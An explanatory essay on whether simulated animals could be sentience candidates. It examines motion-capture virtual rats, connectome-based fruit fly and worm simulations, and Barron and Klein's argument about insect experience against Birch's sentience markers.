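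*Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) presents this dispute as a conversation between three characters. The moderate replies that blindsight is a rare abnormality, and that we have no reason to think unfelt emotions generally drive human behaviour. When a dog chases a ball, the moderate argues, excitement explains the chase better than some unfelt equivalent that we would never suggest for a child. The sceptic answers that a scientific explanation should use only causes independently shown to exist and to produce such effects, and that private experience doesn't qualify. The moderate accepts that using our own experience as evidence loosens a long-standing scientific rule, but thinks the risk is worth taking because refusing to look could leave a great deal of suffering unrecognised.

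The sceptic's standard might be right for settling whether an animal is sentient, but it seems too high for identifying sentience candidates. An animal is a candidate if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient, and blindsight doesn't rule that out.

Another objection is that the markers come from humans. Quaid (2025), in *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, summarises the philosopher Kristin Andrews's argument that theories of consciousness based on humans exclude most animals only distantly related to us. The 2021 list describes what a trait does instead of requiring the human version of it, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

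Early studies found that morphine made crabs respond less to shocks, and reviewers took this as a sign of pain relief. Later experiments showed that it mostly stopped crabs from moving about. Elwood argues that this does little to weaken the case for pain, since crabs may control pain with other chemicals. But he admits that if morphine had worked as a painkiller, people would have counted it as evidence of pain.

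Philosophers disagree about whether a missing marker counts against sentience. A paper whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News traces the dispute partly to whether people choose markers from a theory, by analogy with humans, or by function. By Bayes' theorem, if having a marker makes sentience more likely, definitely lacking it must make sentience less likely, but perhaps only slightly. Birch agrees that a confirmed absence should lower the probability. A crab's indifference to morphine is weak evidence against pain if many animals that feel pain would also be indifferent to it.

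Finally, some scientists think that sentience requires a neocortex. If they are right, wound-guarding cannot show that a fish or a crab feels anything. Others, such as the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, place the basis of sentience in the midbrain, an older region that all vertebrates share. In Merker's account, the midbrain combines information from the senses with the body's needs to select the animal's next action. Birch replies that neither side has the evidence to be certain, and that a marker can be useful even to someone who doubts the theory behind it. For example, someone might be 80 per cent sure that a neocortex is necessary and give Merker's theory the other 20 per cent. Given good evidence that a fish has the kind of system Merker describes, this person would still think that the fish probably feels nothing, but would have to allow nearly a one-in-five chance that it does. That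 chance is too high to ignore when deciding how to treat fish.

### Which criteria could a simulated body meet?

Birch and colleagues wrote their list for living animals. A simulated animal has no nerve tissue, so it can meet the anatomical criteria only if software that does the same job counts, as the table assumes. A "yes" means that engineers could give the simulation that trait, but the trait may be a weaker sign of feeling than it is in an animal.

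| Criterion | Kind | Could a simulated body meet it? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Anatomical | In function only | Sensors for harmful force or heat, and a body that can suffer damage |
| Integrative brain regions | Anatomical | In function only | A part of the network that combines several senses |
| Pathways between the two | Anatomical | In function only | Damage signals that reach that part of the network |
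| Response changed by chemicals | Pharmacological | Only by imitation | A simulated neurotransmitter or drug, whose effects the designer would have to specify |
| Motivational trade-offs | Behavioural | Yes | Rewards and penalties that compete, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Flexible self-protection | Behavioural | Yes | Injuries at particular places, and limbs that can reach or shield them |
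| Associative learning | Behavioural | Yes | Learning or memory that continues after training ends |
| Valuing a painkiller when injured | Behavioural, using a drug | Only by imitation | Lasting injuries, a simulated painkiller, and the ability to learn where to find it |

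## What does a virtual rat trained on motion capture learn?

Researchers built the most lifelike artificial rats to understand how a brain controls a body, though engineers could also build a simulated animal that guards an injured paw or weighs food against danger. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to move a simulated rat as real rats had moved, so that they could compare the network's activity with that of neurons in the rats' brains. The team, from Harvard University and Google DeepMind, published the network's inputs and what earns it a reward, which makes the virtual rodent much easier to check for signs of sentience than a crab.

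### Building the virtual rodent

The movements came from seven female rats. Each spent two or three hours a day alone in a round arena one metre across, while six cameras filmed at 50 frames a second. To encourage the rats to move, the researchers hung a few Cheerios on strings, which a rat could reach by rearing up. Software then located 23 points on the rat's body in three dimensions in every frame of the 607 hours of recordings. Film studios use the same technique, called motion capture, to animate characters.

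Next the team fitted a model skeleton to the points. It has the bone lengths and weight distribution of a real rat, and 74 numbers, which the paper calls degrees of freedom, describe its pose. Three give its position, four give its orientation and 67 describe its joints. The network controls 38 of them by applying torques, or turning forces. Simulated tendons move several segments of the spine, neck or tail together, so not every joint needs a separate control.

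The researchers picked 847 five-second clips for training, about 70 minutes in total. They favoured clips in which the rat was moving, because otherwise the network tended to learn to stay still.

The network has two parts. The encoder receives the real rat's movements over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds, measured from where the virtual body is now, and compresses them into 60 numbers. The decoder combines those numbers with readings from the virtual body's joints and sensors, and outputs the torques. The simulator then computes how the body moves, and the cycle repeats 50 times a second.

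### Inverse dynamics

The network has to work out which forces will produce a given movement, a problem known as inverse dynamics. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of model that brains may use. A forward model predicts the body's next state from its current state and a motor command. An inverse model computes the command needed to reach a desired state.

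As an example, treat a rat's forelimb as a 10-gram weight on the end of a light rod 2 centimetres long, hinged at the shoulder. The torque that the shoulder has to supply is

*τ* = *ml*²*α* + *mgl* sin *θ*

where *m* is the mass, *l* the length of the rod, *α* the angular acceleration we want, *g* the strength of gravity and *θ* the angle between the limb and a line pointing straight down. Suppose we want the limb to swing upwards with an acceleration of 100 radians per second squared. If it is hanging straight down, that takes a torque of 0.4 millinewton-metres. If it is sticking out horizontally, the same acceleration takes about 2.4, or six times as much, because the shoulder also has to hold up the limb's weight. A controller therefore needs to know the body's current position as well as the movement we want.

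The virtual rodent's problem is far harder because it requires 38 torques at once, moving one leg pulls on the rest of the body, and the paws keep hitting the floor. The network learns to handle all this by motion imitation, without being given an equation for it.

Four parts of the reward measure closeness to the real rat: the body's position on the floor, its orientation, the speed at which its joints turn, and the positions of its extremities. The formula for position is

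*r* = exp(−100*d*²)

where *d* is the horizontal distance between the virtual rat's centre of mass and the real one's. With distances in metres, a perfect match scores 1, an error of 1 centimetre scores 0.99 and an error of 10 centimetres scores 0.37. A fifth part is a small penalty for using force. Training also discounts future rewards by 5 per cent per frame, so a reward one second away counts for only about 8 per cent as much as an immediate one. A typical network trained for two or three days, with 4,000 copies of the simulation running in parallel.

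The skills the network learns are specific to its body. When Aldarondo and colleagues trained it to control bodies with between half and twice the normal mass, it often imitated the rats less well, even though it was copying the same movements.

### How well the virtual rodent imitates

The trained network could copy movements that were not in its training data, including walking, rearing, grooming and scratching, so the team could run it on the entire 607 hours. Most of its error came from gradual drift, in which the virtual body moved with the right gait but ended up slightly out of place. Whenever the body strayed too far, the software reset it to the real rat's pose and started again. Networks with a short-term memory did best, particularly on slow movements.

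This is an impressive result in motor control, but the researchers consider their networks suitable for studying control over short timescales, not how a rat organises its behaviour over longer periods. That organisation comes from the recordings. The virtual rodent rears up because a real rat reared up at that point in the recording, perhaps to get a Cheerio. The virtual rodent has no vision or sense of smell, and nothing in its inputs represents the Cheerio.

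### The forerunner had tasks of its own

The same body had first appeared five years earlier, in Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*. That rat had no recordings to copy. The researchers rewarded it for success at four tasks:

- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps;
- collecting blue orbs in a maze;
- climbing out of a hilly, bowl-shaped hollow;
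- touching an orb with a forepaw and touching it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100.

A single network learned all four tasks. It received no signal saying which task it was doing, so it had to infer this from a low-resolution camera on the rat's head. The virtual rat reared, jumped, ran and climbed, and when it galloped it took as many strides per second as real rats do. But its movements did not match theirs exactly.

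Activity in one part of this network changed slowly, over one to ten seconds, and differed greatly from task to task. This part learned by predicting future reward, and Merel and colleagues describe it as representing value. Other layers, whose activity changed within a fraction of a second, controlled movement. The researchers tested this division by holding some units at their average activity while the rat did the two-touch task. Holding 64 units in the last movement layer disrupted the rat's spinning jump. When they held units in the slow part instead, the jump stayed mostly intact, but the rat sometimes missed the orb.

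The slow part therefore helped direct the rat's movements towards things around it. In the 2024 version, which moves much more like a real rat, the recording does this instead. Making an artificial animal look more alive can mean removing functions that a living animal needs. The earlier rat had more of what matters for sentience, because it had to find out what situation it was in and act to get something.

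### MIMIC-MJX and the escape from the bowl

The original training method needed large computing clusters. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a faster, open-source version that can run on a single graphics processor. They applied it to a virtual rat, fruit fly, stick insect, nematode worm and mouse forelimb. The worm has 95 simulated muscles and the mouse forelimb has 9, while the other bodies have motors at their joints. The rat learned to walk, rear and groom. The fly and stick insect learned only to walk, the worm only to crawl, and the mouse forelimb only to reach.

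A good test of imitation is how long the virtual rat can follow a recording before its body strays too far and the software resets it. Zhang and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, from December 2025, that about 75 per cent of the rat's episodes were still running after half a minute and about 40 per cent after two minutes. A later version raises the two-minute figure to about 83 per cent, based on 22 three-hour sessions from seven rats. The training clips lasted only five seconds, so the network had learned much more than a set of short routines.

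The researchers also found a way to use the trained rat without a recording. They call the compressed numbers that pass from the encoder to the decoder a "motor intention", which overstates what they are, since in imitation they only summarise where the real rat's body is about to be. The decoder can take such numbers from any source, so the team replaced the encoder with a new network and rewarded it for getting the rat out of a bowl with bumpy sides, similar to the one in the 2019 tasks.

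The new network learned to escape, but a network that started from scratch with the same torque-driven body failed completely. In the first version of the paper, the team also let the decoder keep learning during the task. That rat escaped too, but its movements were jittery and unnatural, probably because the new learning had overwritten what the decoder had learned from real rats.

Keeping the decoder fixed also limits how fast the rat can run. When the researchers rewarded it for running at a set speed, it could not exceed about 0.6 metres per second, close to the fastest movement that was at all common in its training data. A network trained from scratch reached 2 metres per second, but with an ugly gait. SCAMPER, the 2026 system that moves naturally both in trained tasks and when exploring, largely overcomes this limit. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* reports that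 its rat trotted and galloped much as real rats do, although the hour of recordings it learned from contained neither.

SCAMPER's rat can also forage. It starts in the middle of an arena and searches for treats, each surrounded by a simulated scent. The rat receives the direction in which the scent grows stronger, and a learned switch alternates between heading for a target and making random but ratlike movements. Only the full system, with this switch, could find treats that were far away.

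The four rats differ in how much of an animal's job they do:

| Virtual rat | What determines where it goes | What earns reward | What it senses of its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merel and colleagues | Its own network | Success at four tasks | Images from a head camera; touch |
| Aldarondo and colleagues | A recording of a real rat | Matching the recording without using too much force | Touch |
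| Zhang and colleagues, bowl task | A task network that steers the trained decoder | Moving away from the centre of the bowl | Touch; its position relative to the bowl |
| SCAMPER, foraging task | A task network that steers a trained decoder | Collecting treats | Touch; the direction of a scent |

### Does the virtual rodent meet any conditions for sentience?

The 2024 virtual rodent does not choose its goals. At every moment it receives the next fraction of a second of a real rat's behaviour, and it only has to move its body to match. The virtual rats in the bowl and foraging tasks do choose their own routes, but their designers chose the goals.

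The virtual rat has no energy needs. The penalty for force discourages effort, but no store of energy runs down as the rat moves. It can rear ten thousand times without tiring, and nothing it does could restore its strength. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) uses a newer version of the body, which also has no energy needs. It adds vision and a sense of balance to the touch and joint sensors, but none of these sensors measures the body's internal condition.

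Hunger depends on how much energy an animal has stored, and the virtual rat has no energy store. SCAMPER's foraging rat comes closest to hunger, since it seeks out what its designers call treats. But the paper lists no input that measures how much the rat has eaten, and nothing in the task suggests that the tenth treat is worth less than the first, whereas a real rat stops eating when it is full.

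In *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, Leonardis, Nagamori and colleagues (2025) recorded mice reaching for a drop of water. The researchers had restricted the mice's water, letting their weight fall to as little as 85 per cent of normal, so the mice presumably reached because they were thirsty. The simulated limb has no thirst. It makes almost the same movement, with an average error of less than a millimetre, because it was trained with a reward for matching the mouse's joint angles and a penalty for effort.

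The virtual rodent can't be injured. Force sensors in its paws give a high reading when it lands hard, but no landing can damage its body. If it falls badly behind the recording, the software puts it back in position, undamaged. During training, such a failure cuts off future reward, which trains the network to avoid falling, but the rodent has no wound to protect afterwards. In MIMIC-MJX, the simulator calculates contact only between the ground and the body's extremities. A rat in that system can make the movements of grooming its face, but its paws never touch its face, so it couldn't rub a sore spot even if it had one.

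Finally, the virtual rat does not learn after training. When Aldarondo and colleagues run the finished network on new recordings, the procedure they describe has no step that would change its connections. Its short-term memory carries information from one frame to the next, but a bad fall one day would not change how it moved the next day. This rules out the associative learning that counts as evidence of sentience in animals. Zhang and colleagues also do not try to model how an animal learns over time.

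The virtual rodent's training sets a fixed balance between accuracy and force. One might still argue that this is a motivational trade-off, but nothing that happens to the virtual rodent's body can increase the weight given to saving effort, whereas hunger changes how much shock a goldfish will accept for food.

Because the researchers have listed the virtual rat's inputs and rewards, there is much stronger evidence that it has no energy store, sustains no injuries and does no further learning than there usually is that a crab lacks a marker of sentience.

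### Could the network have learned hunger anyway?

Neural networks often develop internal signals that nobody designed. Someone might argue that a network can't copy a rat very well without forming some equivalent of the rat's motives, just as a person trying to predict what a rat will do next should know when it last ate.

This argument is reasonable for networks that predict behaviour, but the virtual rodent receives the rat's next movements as an input, so it doesn't have to predict them. Information about the rat's hunger would hardly help it work out the torques, and training is unlikely to produce a signal that doesn't improve the reward.

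The argument is stronger for SCAMPER, because part of that system learns which movements a rat tends to make next without receiving those movements as input. But its only inputs are the body's current posture, motion and latest action, and it learned from a single hour of walking, rearing, sitting and grooming. A rat that has just eaten may stand in exactly the same way as one that has not. A network trained to predict weeks of a rat's life, including its meals, would be much more likely to have learned something like hunger.

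### A motor controller is only part of a rat

The virtual rodent is more accurately called a model of a rat's motor controller than a model of a rat. The controller finds the forces needed to carry out a movement that something else has selected. It may also differ from the rat's own controller, because many combinations of forces can produce the same movement. Zhang and colleagues caution that their networks' commands may not be the ones the animal used.

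Bjorn Merker's account bases sentience on the midbrain system that selects an animal's next action. The virtual rodent lacks that system, and a motion-capture recording determines what it does next instead. Someone who accepts Merker's account therefore has no reason to expect the virtual rodent to have feelings, however well it moves.

To make the controller more like a rat, engineers would first have to remove the recording and let the agent select its own actions, as the bowl and foraging rats already do, and then give it several needs that can conflict. An energy store would be easy to add because the simulation already calculates the force the rat uses, so the software could subtract that effort from a store that food refills. The store alone would be no better evidence of feeling than the battery of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger. To matter for sentience, the level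 of the store would also have to change what the agent values, so that a starving rat would cross a dangerous area for a treat that a well-fed rat would ignore.

Simulating damage would take more work. The body would need parts that can be injured and heal slowly, sensors that detect where harm occurs, and paws that can touch the rest of the body. The agent would also need senses that rats rely on heavily, such as whisker touch and hearing. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* describes its rat as effectively blind and deaf.

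More motion capture would help with some of this, but the current recordings cover very little of a rat's life. They show rats alone in a bare arena, with no predators, rivals or pups. Recordings of sick or frightened rats could teach a network how such rats move, but would not by themselves give it a body that can fall ill or anything to fear.

Learning throughout life is probably the hardest ability to add. The virtual rat whose decoder kept learning got out of the bowl but lost its natural gait. A real rat can learn to climb out of a bowl and still walk normally afterwards.

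## What do simulations of fly and worm nervous systems reproduce?

Training determined every connection in the virtual rats' networks, since nobody has mapped a whole rat brain. Researchers have mapped, synapse by synapse, the nervous systems of two much smaller animals, the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, so a simulation of either can start from the animal's own wiring. If that wiring contains whatever makes a fly hungry, or whatever might make it feel something, the simulation could have it too without anyone designing it.

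### From a wiring diagram to a running model

To make a connectome, researchers stain a nervous system with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the mistakes. The corrections for the first complete map of a fly's brain took 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

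The map can be written as a matrix whose entry *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. A modeller also needs to know whether neuron *j* excites or inhibits its targets. Another program predicts from the images which chemical the neuron releases, and the neuron is then given a sign *s*ⱼ of +1 if that chemical excites or −1 if it inhibits.

The simplest way to set this matrix in motion comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They simulated about 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain and gave each connection the strength

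*w*ᵢⱼ = 0.275 mV × *s*ⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ

Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its input, gradually loses what it has added up, and fires if the total gets high enough. Two equations describe it:

*τ*ₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

*τ*ₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input from other neurons. The input fades with a time constant *τ*ₛ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back towards rest with a time constant *τ*ₘ of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage returns to rest. The spike adds *w*ᵢⱼ to the input of each neuron that the firing neuron connects to, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds.

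Suppose one neuron fires onto another through 20 excitatory synapses. The second neuron's input jumps by 5.5 millivolts, but the input fades so quickly that the neuron's voltage rises by only about 0.9 millivolts before falling again. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so it fires only when roughly 160 excitatory synapses act on it at about the same moment.

All the neurons have the same parameters, which Shiu and colleagues took from earlier models and recordings. They tuned only the 0.275. According to Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, who later reused the model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Shiu's team chose that value so that the taste of sugar would activate a feeding muscle.

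This is a drastic simplification, partly because a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong they are, how long their signals take, or how each neuron responds to input. The model also leaves out electrical junctions between neurons, learning, and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond when an animal is, for example, hungry or aroused. Its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active.

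### How much the wiring predicts

The model works far better than one might expect from that list. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. They had tuned the model to get the first result, but the shuffling shows that the tuning works only with the real wiring.

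In a harder test on living flies, the researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 92. Of all 164 predictions that the team tested, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent if this screen is excluded.

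One of the model's correct predictions went against earlier work, which had suggested that a certain class of taste neuron attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding, though not enough to cancel a strong taste of sugar. Experiments showed the same effect in living flies.

The model's failures also show some of what it leaves out. A neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, apparently by silencing another neuron that holds the response back. In the model, nothing holds the response back to begin with, so activating Phantom has no effect. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through a neuropeptide, a kind of neuromodulator that the model lacks.

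Researchers published the connectome of the worm, which has only about 300 neurons, in 1986, but Shiu and colleagues note that anatomy poorly predicts how activity spreads through a living worm. This is probably partly because some signals travel outside the synapses. Some worm modellers therefore include much more biology than the wiring. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes a model that reproduces the neurons' shapes and measured physiology, then connects the neurons to a soft body with muscle fibres in a simulated environment. Nobody has the measurements needed to model a fly in this much detail.

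Another solution is to keep the wiring and find the missing numbers by training. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They trained the network to pick out moving objects in videos, and the activity of its neurons then resembled recordings from the same neurons in live flies. The training had used no such recordings, so this is good evidence that the wiring and the task together narrow down what each neuron does. But this approach needs many more adjustable numbers. Shiu and colleagues, whose own model has one, cite a trained model of this kind with 734.

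### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company called it an upload. Its announcement, which the website Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives the accuracy of the underlying brain model as 95 per cent. That matches the score on the 106 neuron types, where always answering "no" would have scored 87 per cent.

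Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. The virtual fly combines the brain model by Shiu, who now works on the project, with NeuroMechFly, a published body simulation with 87 joints. The software exchanges signals between the two every 15 milliseconds. When the body touches sugar, the software activates the brain's sugar-sensing neurons. "Virtual dust" activates the neurons that sense touch on the antennae.

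In the other direction, the software reads a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Two of them steer, another sets the walking speed, and others start grooming. The team set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Controllers that had learned to imitate real flies then move the legs, much as the decoder moves the virtual rat's limbs.

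The simulated fly's wiring helps determine when it grooms or feeds, but not how it walks. Its brain also receives signals from a version of the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but the company calls these signals "decorative" because they have little effect on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. The fly in the video looks hungry because it heads for food, but it would do so no matter how much it had eaten.

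### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe and their colleagues showed that a lifelike walk can be misleading by building a "digital sphinx" with a worm's brain and a fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes it as an example of what can go wrong when researchers apply deep learning to biology.

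The researchers began with a neural network based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. A second network, the decoder, translated the first network's activity into movements of a simulated fly body. They trained the decoder to imitate the movements of real flies. After training, the simulated body walked like a fly.

*C. elegans* has no legs and crawls by bending its body in waves, so its wiring did not evolve to coordinate six jointed limbs. The fly's gait must have come from training the decoder to imitate recordings, and from the mechanics of the body. The worm's connectome only had to supply activity that the decoder could use.

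Anyone who saw only the sphinx's fly body might conclude that a fly's brain was controlling it. The same mistake is possible when the brain does come from a fly, because a sufficiently flexible decoder could produce the walk whether or not the wiring was a fly's. This is a problem for judging a simulated nervous system by the embodied Turing test, since less can be inferred about the wiring from the behaviour when there is more training between the wiring and the body.

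Brunton and Abe have used connectome models themselves. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, used simulations of the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, to find a small circuit that produces the rhythm of walking. The simulations tested the wiring itself, without a decoder trained to produce walking.

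The sphinx applies only partly to Eon's fly. The fly's walking controllers learned from real flies, so its walking is not evidence for the brain model. But the link from sugar to feeding runs through connections that Shiu and colleagues had already tested without a body.

It applies more directly to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used the fly's whole-brain connectome as the layout of a controller and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated fly. The controller learned from less experience than networks with other layouts. That suggests the fly's wiring is a good starting point for learning to move, but the sphinx shows why we can't infer from the finished walk how a fly's brain produces walking.

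### A fly with an untrained brain

A direct way to test whether the wiring matters is to scramble it and see whether the simulation still works. Minnick and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a connectome of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, which contains 172,433 neurons. They used the same parameter values as the model by Shiu and colleagues and did no training.

The researchers first tested the model without a body, stimulating 15 pathways whose effects in living flies are known. Seven produced the expected effects, but no longer did so when the wiring was scrambled. Generally, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input. One pathway that failed involved the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off. In the model, it could not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron because the wiring map omits the electrical junctions that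 partly connect the two in a real fly. The pathway worked when the researchers added these junctions by hand.

The network then controlled the NeuroMechFly body in nine arenas, which contained 32 odour sources behind walls. The fly reached 95 per cent of them. With a scrambled brain, in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, it reached 18 per cent. A random walk reached 7 per cent.

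A hand-written rule does most of the steering towards food, although the brain appears to be doing it. The rule compares the odour on the left and right of the head to determine which way to turn. The brain adds a number the researchers call valence. The mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, has some output neurons that make real flies approach things and others that make them avoid things. Valence is the number of spikes from the first group minus the number from the second. The fly turns towards the odour if valence is positive and away if it is negative.

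Valence here is only a value signal, and a constant can replace it. When Minnick and colleagues disconnected the mushroom body, the fly reached none of the three sources in a test arena. They then fixed the valence at 0.7, and the fly reached all three every time. The comparison with scrambled wiring therefore shows mainly that the real connections keep the approach neurons firing, and the researchers say it does not show that the connectome can navigate.

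In another experiment, which doesn't depend on that rule, they recorded the commands to the fly's legs during successful runs and replayed them to a fly that started facing 30 degrees to one side. It reached 2 per cent of the sources, compared with 94 per cent when the brain could respond to its senses from the same starting position. So the virtual fly depends on a continuous loop between brain, body and surroundings.

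The simulated fly can also learn, which the virtual rats could not do once their training was over. In a real fly, dopamine released during a bad experience weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, and the fly then avoids the odour it smelled at the time. Minnick and colleagues added this rule to the simulation and switched on a reinforcement signal while the fly was smelling an odour. Before training, all 20 virtual flies went to the odour, and afterwards none did.

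The unmodified simulated network learned to avoid the odour even when the odour was absent during reinforcement. About two thirds of the cells that encode smells were firing all the time, while in a real fly only 5 to 10 per cent respond to any given smell. The researchers had to reduce one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its strength before the network learned only when odour and reinforcement were paired. Even then, they switched on the reinforcement signal themselves. It was not a response to harm, and the simulated fly's own dopamine neurons did not produce it.

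A model shown at the Society for Neuroscience's meeting in November 2026 replaces some of these hand-made links with anatomical ones. Mason McGill of the Janelia research campus said his team had connected each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and had linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许悦, 2026) reports that when the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, its descending neurons showed patterns like those in live flies. Activating those neurons while it walked forward made it turn. The model still uses machine learning, so it would also be worth testing with scrambled wiring.

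### Barron and Klein's argument about insects

Whether a complete simulation of a fly's brain would feel anything depends first on whether flies feel anything. The best-known argument that they do comes from the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein, who build on Bjorn Merker's account of the vertebrate midbrain.

When an animal turns its head, everything it sees shifts, and it has to tell this shift apart from real movement in the world. It must also keep track of where it is to find its way back to food. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, Barron and Klein (2016) argue that the vertebrate midbrain solves both problems by combining information from the senses into a single representation of the world from the animal's own point of view. They consider such a representation sufficient for subjective experience, and they conclude that insects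 have experience too because structures in the insect brain do the same job.

They point mainly to the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain that models how the animal is moving through its surroundings and sends commands to its motor systems. One part contains a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with activity moving around the ring as the fly turns. The World Economic Forum's *Can insects teach us about the origins of consciousness?* (2016), a popular version of the argument, says the system also uses memory and the body's needs so that the insect can choose what to do next.

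The argument is about function, so it doesn't matter that a central complex looks nothing like a midbrain. It also doesn't depend on counting markers. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes it as an argument by analogy that relies on a specific theory, Merker's, so it is only as strong as that theory.

Many of the critics attack that theory. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) argues that evidence from humans suggests the cerebral cortex is necessary for experience. Merker had relied partly on rats without a cortex and on children born with most of theirs missing, who still behave purposefully. The paper objects that such behaviour doesn't show that the midbrain produces feelings. Mallatt, in a commentary that mostly supports Barron and Klein, also calls some of Merker's ideas controversial and suggests how to make the case for insects without them.

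A more basic objection is that performing a function may not be enough for experience. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) points out that experience has no agreed functional definition, and that computers and robots arguably have knowledge of their surroundings, which they use to navigate. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a living room, for example, represents the world centred on itself. Barron and Klein could reply that it doesn't combine the map with bodily needs the way an insect does, but they would then have to explain why that combination produces experience.

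Barron and Klein deny that the worm *C. elegans* has experience because, in their view, it only follows local cues and searches at random. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, reply that worms can learn which way to turn in a T-shaped maze and still go that way after the smell of food has gone. They conclude that Barron and Klein should count worms as conscious too. It seems a stretch to call the worm's memory a map, since remembering one turn requires much less than tracking one's position.

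Zalucki and colleagues also traced how a worm weighs food against an unpleasant smell. Two kinds of sensory neuron and three kinds of interneuron are enough to make the response depend on hunger. Similar circuits in the human spinal cord and retina don't produce experience by themselves, so the researchers conclude that trade-offs are no sign of experience in worms. Birch's criterion for trade-offs is stricter than theirs, but a circuit that small would be easy to simulate, and few people would worry that the resulting program had feelings.

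Klein and Barron (2016) defended their position against three groups of critics in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*, and the dispute is still open. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review research on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep in insects. They take the evidence seriously but say that formal certainty is not yet possible. The evidence is enough to keep considering whether flies are sentient, and Birch ranks insects ahead of worms.

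### Do the simulations have a working central complex?

By Barron and Klein's argument, a simulated fly would be a candidate for experience only if its central complex did what a real one does. The model by Minnick and colleagues includes all the neurons of the central complex and their connections. But when the researchers stimulated each region separately, most parts of the central complex, including one that is part of the compass, had no effect on any other region. Their outgoing connections are mostly inhibitory, and because the rest of the brain was inactive, they had no activity to reduce.

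Other researchers have reproduced the compass on its own. Minnick and colleagues cite a spiking model built from the types of neuron found in that part of the brain, and its activity moves around the ring as it should. This shows that the wiring can support at least one part of what Barron and Klein describe, although a compass alone doesn't yet represent the animal in its world.

The embodied fly doesn't need such a representation because it follows a smell. It compares the smell on its left and right, turns, and repeats this every 50 milliseconds. Barron and Klein say worms behave in much the same way, and for that reason deny that worms have experience. A fairer test would remove the smell and see whether the virtual fly could return to where the food had been.

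The model also lacks bodily needs. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water, but when Minnick and colleagues stimulated the model's water-sensing neurons, the feeding neuron stayed silent, and nothing in the model could make it thirsty. Hunger acts on a fly's brain partly by making its sugar-sensing neurons more sensitive, so engineers could imitate it by adjusting a few numbers. They would also need to give the body an energy store, which the virtual rat needs too.

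Present simulations reproduce some of the paths from sensing to acting and, after some adjustment, one form of learning. They do not reproduce the function that Barron and Klein's argument requires. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has little reason to think these virtual flies have experience, though good reason to think real flies do. That could change soon, because none of the missing parts looks impossible to add.

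### Flies playing video games

On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with Janelia and other partners. The map contains about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Anyone can download it, and within days people had connected it to the video games *Doom*, *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber*, and to Bitcoin trading. Some onlookers feared that the virtual flies were suffering.

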